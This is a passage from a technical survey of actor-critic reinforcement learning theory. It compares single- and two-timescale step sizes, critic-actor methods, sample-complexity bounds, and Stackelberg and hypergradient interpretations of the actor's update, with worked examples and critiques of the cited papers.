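*Optimal Sample Complexity for Single Time-Scale Actor-Critic with Momentum* reduces the noise term from $\eta_k^2$ to $\eta_k^3$. The noise limit is then $\eta_k$, the best exponent is $b=1/2$, and the gap falls like $k^{-1/2}$, so reaching a gap of $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $\epsilon^{-2}$ samples. The critic uses STORM, a variance-reduction method. At each step it computes the TD error of one sample twice, once with the current critic and policy and once with the previous ones. It then corrects its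 running average of past TD errors by the difference, so the average stays usable after the parameters change. The running average is a third learner, with steps of order $1/k$.

STORM alone is not enough, because the policy also changes which states the data come from. The critic therefore draws its samples from a buffer that holds a fixed fraction of all past experience, so memory grows in proportion to the length of the run. In a simulation with 10 states and 5 actions, the method outperformed the version without momentum, but the two versions used different step-size schedules, so this test does not isolate the effect of momentum.

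The exploration assumption is the weak point of this result. It requires the critic's error to shrink at some minimum rate $\lambda>0$, however often each state-action pair occurs. No such $\lambda$ exists for a tabular critic, because the error on each pair shrinks at a rate proportional to that pair's frequency, which can be arbitrarily small. When a softmax policy converges to a deterministic one, some of these frequencies approach zero, as in the two-action example.

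Hamza and Chen point out that exploration assumptions of this kind fail in the tabular case. They avoid these assumptions by generating one continuous run of data with a fixed behaviour policy, separate from the policy being trained, that gives every action a positive probability. They assume only that some policy can get from every state to every other. Without such a policy, no algorithm can keep visiting all states in a single run.

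The critic learns a table of $Q$ values by TD, with a correction for the difference between the two policies. The actor moves its table of action probabilities a fraction $\beta_k$ of the way towards an improved policy, which can be greedy, softmax or natural-gradient, based on the critic's estimates. With a perfect critic and a greedy improved policy, each step multiplies the optimality gap by at most $1-\beta_k(1-\gamma)$. This is much faster than gradient ascent on a softmax policy, which slows down as the policy becomes deterministic.

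Let $V_k$ be the squared gap and $W_k$ the critic's squared error. Hamza and Chen prove two inequalities of the form

$$\mathbb{E}V_{k+1}\le(1-\kappa_1\beta_k)\,\mathbb{E}V_k+D_1\mathbb{E}W_k+\dots$$

$$\mathbb{E}W_{k+1}\le(1-\kappa_2\alpha_k)\,\mathbb{E}W_k+D_2\mathbb{E}V_k+\dots$$

where the dots stand for noise and for the actor's deviation from a greedy choice. If $D_2<\kappa_1\beta_k$ and $D_1<\kappa_2\alpha_k$, each learner's own recovery outweighs the harm it does to the other. Adding the inequalities then shows that the total shrinks by a factor of about $1-\beta_k(1-\gamma)/2$ per step. With steps of order $1/k$ and a large enough constant, the mean squared gap of the last policy falls like $1/T$, apart from a logarithm. That gives $\epsilon^{-2}$ samples for the gap.

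The critic must still be faster by a constant factor, because the theorem requires $\beta_k/\alpha_k$ to stay below a threshold that depends on the transition probabilities. "Single-timescale" therefore does not mean equal step sizes. The constants are also very large. For a problem with 10 equally visited states, 5 actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and a uniformly random behaviour policy, the better of the two bounds is about $10^{24}\epsilon^{-2}$, ignoring the mixing rate and logarithms. Hamza and Chen expect that the dependence on these quantities can be improved. Their bound describes growth rates and can't be used to decide how long to train.

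### A fast actor and a slow critic

Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin (2022), in *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?*, reversed the two speeds, so that $\alpha_k/\beta_k\to0$. They call the result a critic-actor method. The usual order imitates policy iteration. With the reversed order, the actor finds the best response to an almost fixed value table, and the critic then moves its values towards the cost of acting that way. This imitates value iteration, the classical method that repeatedly replaces each state's value with the lowest available sum of immediate cost and discounted next value:

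$$V(s)\leftarrow\min_a\Big[c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)V(s')\Big].$$

Value iteration never evaluates a policy fully, so the critic has no need to settle before the policy changes.

The algorithm stores both the actor and the critic as tables. The actor has one softmax parameter for each state-action pair, clipped to $[-\theta_0,\theta_0]$, and changes it by $\beta_k[V(s)-c-\gamma V(s')]$, where $c$ is the observed cost. An action becomes more probable when its estimated cost, $c+\gamma V(s')$, is lower than the current estimate of the state's value, $V(s)$.

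The method does not imitate value iteration exactly. Bhatnagar and colleagues describe the fast actor as settling on the lowest-cost actions, but this fails when $V(s)$ is too high. In the example with one state and costs of 0 and 1, with $\gamma=0.9$ and $V=20$, the average updates are proportional to $20-0-18=2$ for the first action and $20-1-18=1$ for the second, so both parameters rise to $\theta_0$ and the policy becomes uniform. The critic then lowers $V$ at a rate of 1.5, while value iteration would lower it at 2. Once $V$ falls below 10, the second action's parameter starts to fall and the policy shifts to the lower-cost action. More generally, the critic's value falls while some action has a cost plus discounted next value below it, and rises when no action does, so the method still moves towards the optimal values.

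The convergence theorem says that for any accuracy, there is a large enough $\theta_0$ for which the policy's values end up within that accuracy of the optimum with probability one. It applies to tabular discounted problems in which every state-action pair keeps receiving updates. Its step-size conditions allow pairs such as $1/k$ and $(\log k)/k$ but exclude slower power laws such as $k^{-0.75}$. Most of the experiments used the excluded power laws, but separate runs with permitted schedules also performed well.

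Bhatnagar and colleagues compared the two orders in seven grid-world settings, with 5 runs of $10^8$ steps each. In three settings, the critic-actor's value estimates were much closer to the optimal values, with errors of 18, 22 and 156 against 79, 81 and 370 for the actor-critic. In the other four, the errors were nearly the same. The average rewards differed by less than one point in every setting, and most were between 76 and 92. Better value estimates did not produce noticeably better policies, and Bhatnagar and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner.

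When the policy is almost fixed, the critic's average update is linear in $w$, which is why TD learning with linear features converges. The reversed order loses this advantage. Because the actor responds quickly, the critic's update contains a minimum over actions, as in Q-learning (which learns action values directly and has no actor), and can diverge with function approximation.

Panda and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms*, analyse a version with average reward and a projected linear critic. An earlier analysis needed $\epsilon^{-(2+\delta)}$ samples, where $\delta>0$ depended on the gap between the exponents. The new schedule removes $\delta$ by using the same exponent for both learners and separating them only by a logarithm:

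$$\alpha_k\propto k^{-\nu},\qquad \beta_k\propto\sqrt{\ln k}\;k^{-\nu}.$$

When $\nu=1/2$, the critic's average squared error falls below $\epsilon$ after about $\epsilon^{-2}$ samples. A companion theorem bounds the actor's average direction at the current critic.

Two details limit this result. With equal constants, the actor's step size is only about 3.7 times the critic's after a million steps and 5.3 times after a trillion. The theorems also assume the natural actor-critic paper's lower bound on $(\psi^\top x)^2$, which cannot hold with two or more parameters. The plain critic-actor does not use the Fisher matrix, so its own bound may hold without this assumption.

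In neural network experiments on three standard control and game tasks with ten seeds, the new schedule had the highest average reward on two tasks and tied for the highest on the third. Most differences from the single-timescale method were within one standard error. On Acrobot, where each step gives a reward of $-1$ until the robot arm reaches a target height, the new schedule's average reward was $-0.9983$. This is roughly one success in 590 steps, so even the best method had barely learned the task.

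### Whether separation is needed

The table compares the bounds. Its last column is valid only where gradient domination holds and the critic's features cause no error.

| Work | Setting | Critic and actor steps | $\epsilon$ bounds | Samples | Samples for a gap of $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Average reward, linear critic, one run | $k^{-2/5}$, $k^{-3/5}$ | Squared gradient norm | $\epsilon^{-2.5}$ | $\epsilon^{-5}$ |
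| Xu and colleagues, ordinary gradient | Discounted, compatible critic, simulated returns | $k^{-2/5}$, $k^{-3/5}$ | Squared gradient norm | $\epsilon^{-2.5}$ | $\epsilon^{-5}$ |
| Xu and colleagues, natural gradient | Same | $k^{-1/2}$, $k^{-3/4}$ | Gap | $\epsilon^{-4}$ | $\epsilon^{-4}$ |
| Olshevsky and Gharesifard | Discounted, linear critic, independent samples | Fixed ratio | Squared gradient norm | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | $\epsilon^{-4}$ |
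| *Optimal Sample Complexity for Single Time-Scale Actor-Critic with Momentum* | Discounted, tables, independent samples | Both $k^{-1/2}$ | Gap | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | $\epsilon^{-2}$ |
| Hamza and Chen | Discounted, tables, one run of a fixed policy | Both $1/k$ | Gap | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | $\epsilon^{-2}$ |
| Panda and Bhatnagar (2025) | Average reward, linear critic, fast actor | $k^{-1/2}$, $\sqrt{\ln k}\,k^{-1/2}$ | Critic's squared error | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | No direct conversion |

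Part of the extra sample requirement that the table seems to show for two-timescale methods comes from the proofs, although supporters of a single timescale attribute it to separation. Suppose the coupled argument removes the lag term from the bound of Wu and colleagues, and the exponents differ by $\Delta=b-a$. The two remaining terms balance at $a=(1-\Delta)/2$, which gives $\epsilon^{-2/(1-\Delta)}$ samples, or $\epsilon^{-2.5}$ at $\Delta=0.2$ and about $\epsilon^{-2.04}$ at $\Delta=0.02$. By this measure, a step-size ratio that grows like a power of $k$ increases the number of samples needed, but one that grows like a logarithm adds almost nothing. The comparison table in the 2025 critic-actor paper lists an earlier two-timescale method, with a different kind of critic, that needs $\epsilon^{-2}$ samples, although the paper presents that rate as previously out of reach for such methods.

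Panda and Bhatnagar reply in the 2025 paper that single-timescale methods have no guarantee of almost-sure stability, and that only methods with several timescales can have one. The first claim is a fair description of Chen and Zhao's result, which bounds expected errors averaged over a run. Such a bound does not guarantee that individual runs stay bounded, as the example of rare spikes showed.

Boundedness and convergence with probability one do not always require separated step sizes. With a constant ratio, the two updates form one ordinary stochastic approximation. In the linear example with $\tau=10$ and $\beta_k=1/k$, Borkar and Meyn's theorem gives both properties. Di Castro and Meir's tracking result, which uses a projected critic, also holds with probability one. One version of Hamza and Chen's critic averages over the next action instead of sampling it. If rewards lie between 0 and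 1, $\alpha_k\le1$ and the table starts at zero, the critic's table entries stay between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, whatever the ratio. The advantage of separation is that the user need not know the threshold.

The critic-actor schedule does not combine both advantages either. Panda and Bhatnagar state that their step sizes meet the Robbins-Monro conditions for $\nu>1/2$, but the $\epsilon^{-2}$ rate requires $\nu=1/2$. At $\nu=0.55$, the bound rises to about $\epsilon^{-2.2}$. A single-timescale method with the same exponent would also meet the conditions. The critic stays bounded because the algorithm projects it, not because the actor is faster.

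Hamza and Chen (2026) partly resolve the disagreement. They prove that the last policy's gap goes to zero in mean square when the ratio of step sizes is constant. This is weaker than convergence with probability one. Their combined inequality has nearly the form the martingale approach needs, and its noise terms have a finite sum with $1/k$ steps. But it bounds overall expectations, while the martingale theorem needs a bound that holds given the past. Proving almost-sure convergence this way would therefore require a further argument about correlated data.

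On the two-timescale side, Panda and Bhatnagar's concentration bound from September 2026 does describe individual runs. With $\alpha_k$ of order $k^{-1/2}$ and $\beta_k$ of order $1/k$, and for any large enough starting time $n_0$, the actor's error satisfies

$$|\theta_k-\theta^*|\;\lesssim\;\frac{n_0^{3/4}}{k\sqrt{\epsilon_2}}+n_0^{-1/4}\Big(1+\log^{1/4}\frac1{\epsilon_1}\Big)\quad\text{for all }k\ge n_0$$

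with probability at least $1-\epsilon_1-\epsilon_2$. The bound holds at all later times at once, so a run that enters the region is likely to stay there. The size of the region is of order $n_0^{-1/4}$, and halving it means starting the clock 16 times later. With $n_0=10^6$, both probabilities at 0.05 and all constants equal to 1, the bound is about 0.21 at first and approaches 0.07.

The result relies on a strong assumption, that $J$ is strongly concave on the set of allowed parameters. This means that $J$ curves downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, so it has a single optimum. The two-action example violates this assumption because $J$ curves upwards wherever the policy prefers the worse action. The algorithm also projects both learners, which again forces them to stay bounded. In the experiments, the distance to $\theta^*$ fell steadily on three standard tasks. Panda and Bhatnagar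 estimated $\theta^*$ by averaging long runs of the same algorithm, so the plots show that runs approach a common endpoint but not that it is the best policy.

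## When a slow actor is already a leader

The two step sizes determine how closely the critic follows $w^*(\theta)$, but not which way the actor moves once the critic has caught up. Borkar's theorem applies to any Lipschitz direction $f(\theta,w)$ and gives convergence to a resting point of $\theta'=f(\theta,w^*(\theta))$, even if that point is a poor choice for the actor. Game theory gives a way to judge the direction, since a leader's gradient should include how its own move changes the follower's response.

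### The total derivative

Zheng, Fiez and colleagues (2021), in *Stackelberg Actor-Critic*, treat the actor and the critic as the two players of a Stackelberg game. For a leader with cost $f_1$ and a follower with cost $f_2$, the game is

$$\min_\theta\; f_1(\theta,w^*(\theta)),\qquad w^*(\theta)=\arg\min_w f_2(\theta,w).$$

The leader's cost is then a function of $\theta$ alone, $F(\theta)=f_1(\theta,w^*(\theta))$, and the chain rule gives its gradient:

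$$\nabla F(\theta)=\partial_\theta f_1+\Big(\frac{dw^*}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\partial_w f_1.$$

The first term is the partial gradient, with the follower held fixed. The second is the extra term, and the sum is the total derivative, or hypergradient. There is usually no formula for $w^*(\theta)$, but the implicit function theorem gives its slope without one. The best response satisfies $\partial_wf_2(\theta,w^*(\theta))=0$ for every $\theta$, so the derivative of this expression with respect to $\theta$ is also zero:

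$$\partial^2_{w\theta}f_2+\partial^2_{ww}f_2\,\frac{dw^*}{d\theta}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{dw^*}{d\theta}=-\big(\partial^2_{ww}f_2\big)^{-1}\partial^2_{w\theta}f_2.$$

The solution concept, a differential Stackelberg equilibrium, is local. It is a point where $\nabla F$ and $\partial_wf_2$ are zero, $F$ curves upwards in every direction of $\theta$, and $f_2$ curves upwards in every direction of $w$.

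A TD critic doesn't quite fit this description, because it does not minimise a fixed loss. The matrix of derivatives of a gradient is always symmetric. The average direction of a linear TD critic is $A_\theta w+b_\theta$, and $A_\theta$ is usually not symmetric, so no function of $w$ has this direction as its gradient. But the derivation above used only the fact that some expression is zero at the follower's limit. For a critic that solves $g(\theta,w)=0$, the same steps give

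$$\frac{dw^*}{d\theta}=-(\partial_wg)^{-1}\,\partial_\theta g.$$

For the linear critic, $\partial_wg=A_\theta$, so the uniform definiteness condition on $A_\theta$ that lets the critic track a moving target also guarantees that $A_\theta^{-1}$ exists and stays bounded.

Computing the extra term does not require the whole matrix $dw^*/d\theta$. It is enough to solve one linear system for a vector $v$ with one entry per critic parameter:

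$$(\partial_wg)^\top v=\partial_wf_1,\qquad \text{extra term}=-(\partial_\theta g)^\top v.$$

### Best responses without anticipation

A fast follower keeps $w$ close to $w^*(\theta)$, but it does not add the extra term to the leader's update. A two-variable game shows the difference. The leader chooses $\theta$ to minimize $\theta^2/2+w$, and the follower chooses $w$ to minimize $(w-\theta)^2/2$, so $w^*(\theta)=\theta$.

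If both players descend their partial gradients, the equations are

$$\theta'=-\theta,\qquad w'=\tau(\theta-w).$$

The eigenvalues are $-1$ and $-\tau$, so the pair converges to $(0,0)$ for every $\tau>0$, and the leader's cost there is 0. With the follower's response included, the leader's cost is $F(\theta)=\theta^2/2+\theta$, which is lowest at $\theta=-1$. A leader that descends the total derivative, $\theta+1$, therefore converges to $(-1,-1)$, where its cost is $-1/2$.

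The partial-gradient pair meets every condition of the two-timescale theorem, so a noisy version would converge to $(0,0)$ with probability one. This limit is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can lower its own cost while the other's choice stays fixed, but it is not the Stackelberg solution. If the leader moves from 0 to $-0.1$ and the follower doesn't respond, the leader's cost rises to 0.005. Once the follower responds, the cost falls to $-0.095$. The partial gradient measures only the first effect, whatever $\tau$ is. The leader could measure the second by changing $\theta$, waiting for the follower to settle and then comparing costs.

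*Bilevel Policy Optimization with Nyström Hypergradients* (Prakash, He and colleagues, 2025) lists two separate requirements for actor-critic learning, that the critic should learn a best response to the actor and that the actor should follow a hypergradient. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019) likewise combines a slower leader with a leader update that uses the follower's reaction curve. *Sample-Efficient Hypergradient Estimation for Decentralized Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a baseline, which it labels naive, that uses only the partial gradient at the follower's best response.

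The extra term matters most when the follower has goals of its own. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) gives a formula, credited to Kudo and colleagues, for the gradient of a leader that controls the rewards and transition probabilities of another agent's environment. The gradient has one part for the leader's own reward, one for the transitions and one for the follower's behaviour. The last part, which no choice of step sizes can supply, multiplies how good each follower action is for the leader by the gradient of that action's value to the follower.

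### Games in which the extra term is zero

The extra term is a product of two factors, so it vanishes if the follower's best response does not depend on $\theta$ or if the leader's cost has zero gradient in $w$ at the best response. The second condition holds in zero-sum games, where $f_2=-f_1$, because the follower's best response satisfies $\partial_wf_2=0$ and therefore $\partial_wf_1=0$.

For example, let $f_1=\theta w-w^2/2$, which the leader minimises and the follower maximises. The follower's best response is $w^*=\theta$. The leader's partial gradient is $w$, so at the best response it equals $\theta$, which is also the slope of $F(\theta)=\theta^2/2$. Away from the best response the two differ. At $\theta=1$ and $w=0$, the partial gradient is 0 but the slope is 1. In this game, the leader therefore needs only a follower that adapts fast enough to stay near its best response. *Gradient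 Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (2020) proves a similar local result for zero-sum games, in the limit as $\tau$ grows.

The same argument covers players that share one cost, and any leader whose cost is a multiple of the follower's plus a function of $\theta$. It does not cover actor-critic methods, because the critic minimises a prediction error while the actor maximises a return. Raising all of the critic's estimates raises the estimated return even when the critic is at its limit, so an actor has to get the extra term another way.

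### How the policy gradient theorem includes the response

The policy gradient theorem already contains the extra term. Take a discounted problem that starts in $s_0$. The leader's objective is the critic's estimate of the return,

$$f_1(\theta,Q)=\sum_a\pi_\theta(a|s_0)\,Q(s_0,a),$$

and the critic's equation says that each $Q(s,a)$ equals the reward plus the discounted value of what follows under $\pi_\theta$. Its solution is $Q_\theta$, so $f_1(\theta,Q_\theta)=V_\theta(s_0)=J(\theta)$. Following the proof by Sutton and colleagues, we differentiate $V_\theta(s)$ with the product rule:

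$$\nabla V_\theta(s)=\underbrace{\sum_a\nabla\pi_\theta(a|s)\,Q_\theta(s,a)}_{u(s)}+\sum_a\pi_\theta(a|s)\,\nabla Q_\theta(s,a).$$

At $s=s_0$, the first sum is the partial gradient and the second is the extra term. The immediate reward of a given action does not depend on $\theta$, so $\nabla Q_\theta(s,a)=\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\nabla V_\theta(s')$. Therefore

$$\nabla V_\theta(s)=u(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla V_\theta(s')\mid s].$$

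Substituting this equation into itself $n$ times leaves a remainder of size $\gamma^n$ times a bounded quantity, which goes to zero. The result is

$$\nabla J(\theta)=u(s_0)+\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}[u(s_t)].$$

The term for the critic's response is a sum of ordinary partial gradients at the later states of the episode. By updating in every state it visits, with weight $\gamma^t$ at step $t$, the actor includes this term without having to differentiate the critic.

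In the average-reward proof, the equation for $\nabla V_\theta(s)$ has no discount and contains an additional $-\nabla J(\theta)$. Averaging it over the stationary distribution $\mu_\theta$ cancels the $\nabla V_\theta$ terms on both sides, because one more transition leaves $\mu_\theta$ unchanged. This leaves $\nabla J(\theta)=\sum_s\mu_\theta(s)\,u(s)$.

A two-step chain shows the three calculations side by side. An episode starts in $s_0$, which has only one action, and moves to $s_1$. There the policy takes a reward of 1 with probability $\sigma(\theta)=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and otherwise gets nothing, and the episode ends. The discount factor is 0.9. The critic stores one value for each state, and its equations are $w_1=\sigma(\theta)$ and $w_0=0.9\,w_1$. At $\theta=0$:

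- Differentiating the critic's value $w_0$ with the critic held fixed gives 0, because the policy makes no choice in $s_0$.
- The total derivative gives $dw_1/d\theta=0.25$ and $dw_0/d\theta=0.9\times0.25=0.225$.
- The policy gradient theorem gives the slope in $s_1$, 0.25, times the discounted weight of $s_1$, 0.9, which is again 0.225.

In this problem, an actor that does gradient ascent on the critic's estimate for the start state would never move, however fast the critic learns, while one that follows the policy gradient theorem moves at the correct rate.

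Konda and Tsitsiklis use an actor of the second kind. With a TD(1) critic and compatible features, it follows $-\nabla J(\theta)$ on average once the critic is at its limit. This gradient is already a total derivative because $J(\theta)$ is the policy's true cost, with nothing held fixed, so their actor is a leader for $J$ and needs no additional term. The slow step size makes the gradient available by keeping the critic near its limit, but the policy gradient theorem is why this is the leader's gradient.

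### The exact gap for an arbitrary critic

*Characterizing the Gap Between Actor-Critic and Policy Gradient* (Wen, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) calculates how far an actor-critic update is from $\nabla J$ for an arbitrary critic $Q_w$. It distinguishes two actors, which we can call start-weighted and visit-weighted. The start-weighted actor puts $Q_w$ into the formula for $J$ and then differentiates with $w$ fixed, which weights each state by how often episodes start there. The visit-weighted actor differentiates $J$ first and then puts $Q_w into the policy gradient formula, which weights each state by its discounted visits. Konda and Tsitsiklis's actor is the average-cost version of the visit-weighted one.

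The calculation rests on the critic's Bellman residual $\delta_w(s,a)$, its average TD error for a state-action pair. Let $d_\theta(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of visits to the pair. (Wen and colleagues multiply everything by $1-\gamma$, which changes only the scale.) Then for any $w$,

$$J(\theta)=f_1(\theta,Q_w)+\sum_{s,a}d_\theta(s,a)\,\delta_w(s,a).$$

The sum telescopes. Along an episode, each estimate $Q_w$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the first.

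Their first theorem follows by differentiation. The start-weighted actor omits the gradient of the whole sum, while the visit-weighted actor omits only the part that comes from changes in $d_\theta$, with the residuals held fixed. Suppose the critic in the two-step chain values the rewarded action at 0.5 instead of 1. The visit-weighted direction is then $0.9\times0.25\times0.5=0.1125$. The rewarded action's residual is 0.5 and its discounted visits grow at a rate of 0.225, so the omitted part is $0.5\times0.225=0.1125$. Adding the two gives the full gradient, 0.225.

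Wen and colleagues then treat the pair as a Stackelberg game in which the actor maximises $f_1$ and the critic minimises its squared residual. They prove that the total derivative equals $\nabla J$ under three assumptions:

- the critic is a table with one entry per state-action pair;
- the critic's loss weights pairs by the current policy's own $d_\theta$;
- the starting distribution gives every state, and the policy every action, a positive probability.

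The critic's equation is $g=d_\theta\,\delta_w=0$, with one component per pair. The left side of the identity above does not depend on $w$, so $\partial_wf_1=-(\partial_wg)^\top\mathbf 1$, where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. The linear system for $v$ then gives $v=-\mathbf 1$, so the extra term is the gradient of $\sum d_\theta\delta_w$, which is exactly what the start-weighted actor leaves out.

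The argument never uses $\delta_w=0$, so with exact derivatives the total derivative is correct even for a critic that lags behind. Wen and colleagues were surprised to get the same answer when the critic uses a semi-gradient, which treats the next state's value as a constant. The argument explains this result, because the answer depends on the solution of the critic's equation, and both versions have the same solution.

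The table assumption is stronger than necessary. If the critic's limit makes $\sum d_\theta\delta_w$ zero for every $\theta$, its estimate for the start equals $J(\theta)$ for every $\theta$, so the total derivative is $\nabla J$. A linear TD critic that weights its data by $d_\theta$ makes this sum zero whenever it can add a constant to all its estimates. For example, if the critic in the two-step chain uses a single value $w$ for both states, its equation is $(0.9w-w)+0.9(\sigma(\theta)-w)=0$, so $w=0.9\,\sigma(\theta)$. The total derivative at $\theta=0$ is then the correct 0.225, although the estimate for $s_1$ is 0.45 instead of 0.5.

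### Two algorithms and their tests

The derivative of $d_\theta$ is hard to get from data. A batch of stored transitions is a fixed list, so software cannot differentiate the list's dependence on $\theta$. Wen and colleagues note that their sampled Stackelberg algorithm, Stack-AC, loses this derivative. Without it, the extra term is $\sum d_\theta\,\partial_\theta\delta_w$, and adding that to the partial gradient gives the visit-weighted update. At best, Stack-AC therefore reproduces an ordinary actor-critic method while doing more linear algebra.

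Regularisation can take the corrected update further from the target. To make the critic's second-derivative matrix safe to invert, Wen and colleagues add 0.5 to its diagonal. For a tabular critic, the diagonal entries are proportional to visit frequencies. In a grid with 100 cells and four actions, the average frequency is 0.0025, so adding 0.5 shrinks the correction to about 1% of its size or less, which leaves almost the same update as the start-weighted actor's.

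The second algorithm, Residual Actor-Critic (Res-AC), estimates the missing part with a second critic, which learns values in the usual way but with the first critic's residual as its reward. The actor uses the sum of the two estimates in the policy gradient formula. If the second critic were exact, the sum would be $Q_\theta$. This gives the actor an incentive to visit state-action pairs whose values the first critic underestimates and to avoid those it overestimates.

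If both critics are linear TD critics with the same features and data, then once the first has converged, its residual is orthogonal to every feature and the second learns nothing. The method can remove error from lag, but it removes approximation error only if the second critic can represent something the first cannot.

Wen and colleagues first tested these ideas in a grid of four connected rooms with one goal cell, using a tabular critic and a tabular softmax actor. In one version the rewards and transitions were known, so they could compute every update exactly. The true policy gradient quickly reached the best performance, while both actor-critic versions were much slower, even though the critic's loss was very small after 2,000 iterations. They took this as evidence for using the policy gradient even when the critic is accurate, but that goes too far. With an exact critic, the visit-weighted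 update is the policy gradient, so the slow progress of that update means that the critic's values were still wrong. They can be wrong even when the residual is small. At the discount factor of 0.9 listed for the grid, a constant residual of 0.01 corresponds to a value error of 0.1.

In the sampled version, with three runs per method, Res-AC learned fastest. The visit-weighted actor-critic reached a similar final return but needed over 150,000 more steps of experience. Stack-AC and the start-weighted method finished lower. They performed about equally, which the regularisation would explain. Wen and colleagues attribute Stack-AC's result to the inaccurate sampled derivative. The start-weighted actor could learn in this task because episodes started in a random free cell, so start weighting reached every state. It would have learned nothing in the two-step chain, which always starts in $s_0$.

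They also modified soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used method for continuous actions that rewards randomness in the policy, and ran it on three simulated control tasks with five runs each. The Res-AC version learned faster than the others on all three tasks and performed better at the end of training on one. The Stackelberg version did about as well as plain SAC. Plain SAC improved significantly with ten critic updates per actor update instead of one, as the timescale argument predicts.

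The gain from Res-AC also depends on limiting the residuals that serve as rewards. Training was unstable without a limit, and the best limit ranged from 1 to 6 across the tasks. Wen and colleagues suggest setting it to the largest TD error seen in an ordinary SAC run, which means training twice.

### A two-timescale method that computes the term

Hong, Wai and colleagues (2020), in *A Two-Timescale Stochastic Algorithm Framework for Bilevel Optimization*, analyse leader-follower problems in general. Their algorithm is a single loop in which the follower takes large steps down its own noisy gradient, and the leader takes small steps along an estimate of the total derivative at the follower's current $w$. It therefore has both the separation and the extra term. (They write $\alpha$ for the slow step and $\beta$ for the fast one. The symbols here keep $\alpha$ for the follower.)

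One of their test problems shows why the extra term can be necessary. The leader assigns weights to 50,000 training images, of which about 40% may have corrupted labels. The follower trains a classifier on the weighted images, and the leader's cost is the classifier's error on separate, clean images. The weights do not appear directly in that cost, so the partial gradient is zero and a leader without the extra term would never change the weights. Averaged over three runs, the method did better than three earlier algorithms for the same number of samples.

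The inverse matrix in the extra term is the expensive part. Hong and colleagues estimate it from the series

$$H^{-1}=c\sum_{p\ge0}(I-cH)^p,$$

where $H=\partial^2_{ww}f_2$ and $c$ is a small constant. They cut the series off after $t$ terms, pick one term at random, and compute it with a fresh noisy sample of $H$ for each factor. The bias falls geometrically with $t$, so about $\log k$ samples at step $k$ are enough. The rate depends on how flat the follower's problem is. If the smallest curvature is 0.1, the largest is 1 and the variance in their bound is 1, reducing the bias a hundredfold takes up to about 460 terms.

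The analysis assumes that $f_2$ is strongly convex in $w$ for every $\theta$ (the upward-curving counterpart of strongly concave) and that the follower faces no constraints. The results depend on the shape of $F$:

| Shape of $F$ | Follower's step | Leader's step | Leader's error after $K$ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | $k^{-2/3}$ | $k^{-1}$ | squared distance to the optimum, $K^{-2/3}$ |
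| Convex | $K^{-1/2}$ | $K^{-3/4}$ | cost above the optimum, $K^{-1/4}$ |
| Not convex | $K^{-2/5}$ | $K^{-3/5}$ | squared gradient norm without constraints, $K^{-2/5}$ |

The last row has the same exponents and rate as the bound of Wu and colleagues for basic actor-critic, so estimating the extra term did not worsen the order. The proof for that row couples the two errors, much as the small-gain argument does. The coupling itself only requires the ratio of slow to fast step size to be below a fixed threshold. That threshold is smaller when the follower's problem is flat, when its best response moves quickly, or when the leader's gradient is sensitive to errors in $w$.

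Hong and colleagues then apply the framework to actor-critic learning, where they drop the explicit computation. The critic is a linear TD critic. The actor multiplies the probability of each action by $e^{\beta Q_w(s,a)/(1-\gamma)}$ and rescales, which is a natural-gradient step. They estimate the total derivative using the policy gradient formula with $Q_w$ in place of $Q_\theta$. They justify this by assuming that the features represent $Q_\theta$ exactly for every policy, which makes the formula exact once the critic reaches its limit. With steps of $K^{-1/2}$ and $K^{-3/4}$, the expected optimality gap falls like $K^{-1/4}$, so reaching a gap of $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $\epsilon^{-4}$ samples. This matches the natural-gradient result of Xu and colleagues.

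That assumption also hides a mismatch in the formulation. The formulation defines the critic's problem as minimising the squared Bellman residual, but a TD critic follows a semi-gradient and solves a different equation. The two have the same solution when the features are exact, but generally not otherwise, and when the solutions differ, the formulated game doesn't describe the algorithm.

The theorem also requires the critic's average feature matrix to be uniformly positive definite. Hong and colleagues list tabular critics as a special case of exact features, but a tabular critic violates this condition when the policy can become nearly deterministic, as in the two-action example.

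Zheng and colleagues remark that Hong and colleagues' assumptions make the total derivative equal to the individual gradient, which an ordinary actor follows. This is true of the visit-weighted update but not of the partial gradient of Hong and colleagues' stated objective, which averages over starting states. In the two-step chain, that partial gradient is 0 even with an exact critic. Zheng and colleagues also call Wen and colleagues' assumptions strong, and propose algorithms that compute the extra term in deep reinforcement learning without them.

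### When the equality fails

With an approximate critic, the ordinary actor's direction and the total derivative of the critic's average estimate can both differ from $\nabla J$ and from each other. The total derivative here includes the policy's effect on the critic's data. This happens at $\theta=0$ in the earlier example with one state and three actions, whose costs are 0, 0 and 3.

| Critic's features | Ordinary actor's gradient | Total derivative | True gradient |
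|---|---|---|---|
| The score only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A constant and $(-1,2,-1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, the critic's estimates average to zero under every policy, so their average does not change with $\theta$, but compatible features still give the ordinary actor the exact gradient. In the second row, the critic cannot represent what the actor needs, but its average estimate equals $J(\theta)$ for every $\theta$, so the total derivative gives the correct gradient. Adding the extra term to a method with compatible features can therefore make it worse, and whether a claim that the hypergradient corrects the actor holds depends on which objective is differentiated.

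A table critic trained on off-policy data still converges to $Q_\theta$ in every entry, whatever the weights on the state-action pairs, as long as the data cover every pair. The total derivative is therefore still $\nabla J$. The limit of an approximate critic, however, depends on those weights. If the critic in the second row learns from a fixed dataset, its limit no longer depends on $\theta$, so the extra term is zero and the total derivative falls from 1 to 0.

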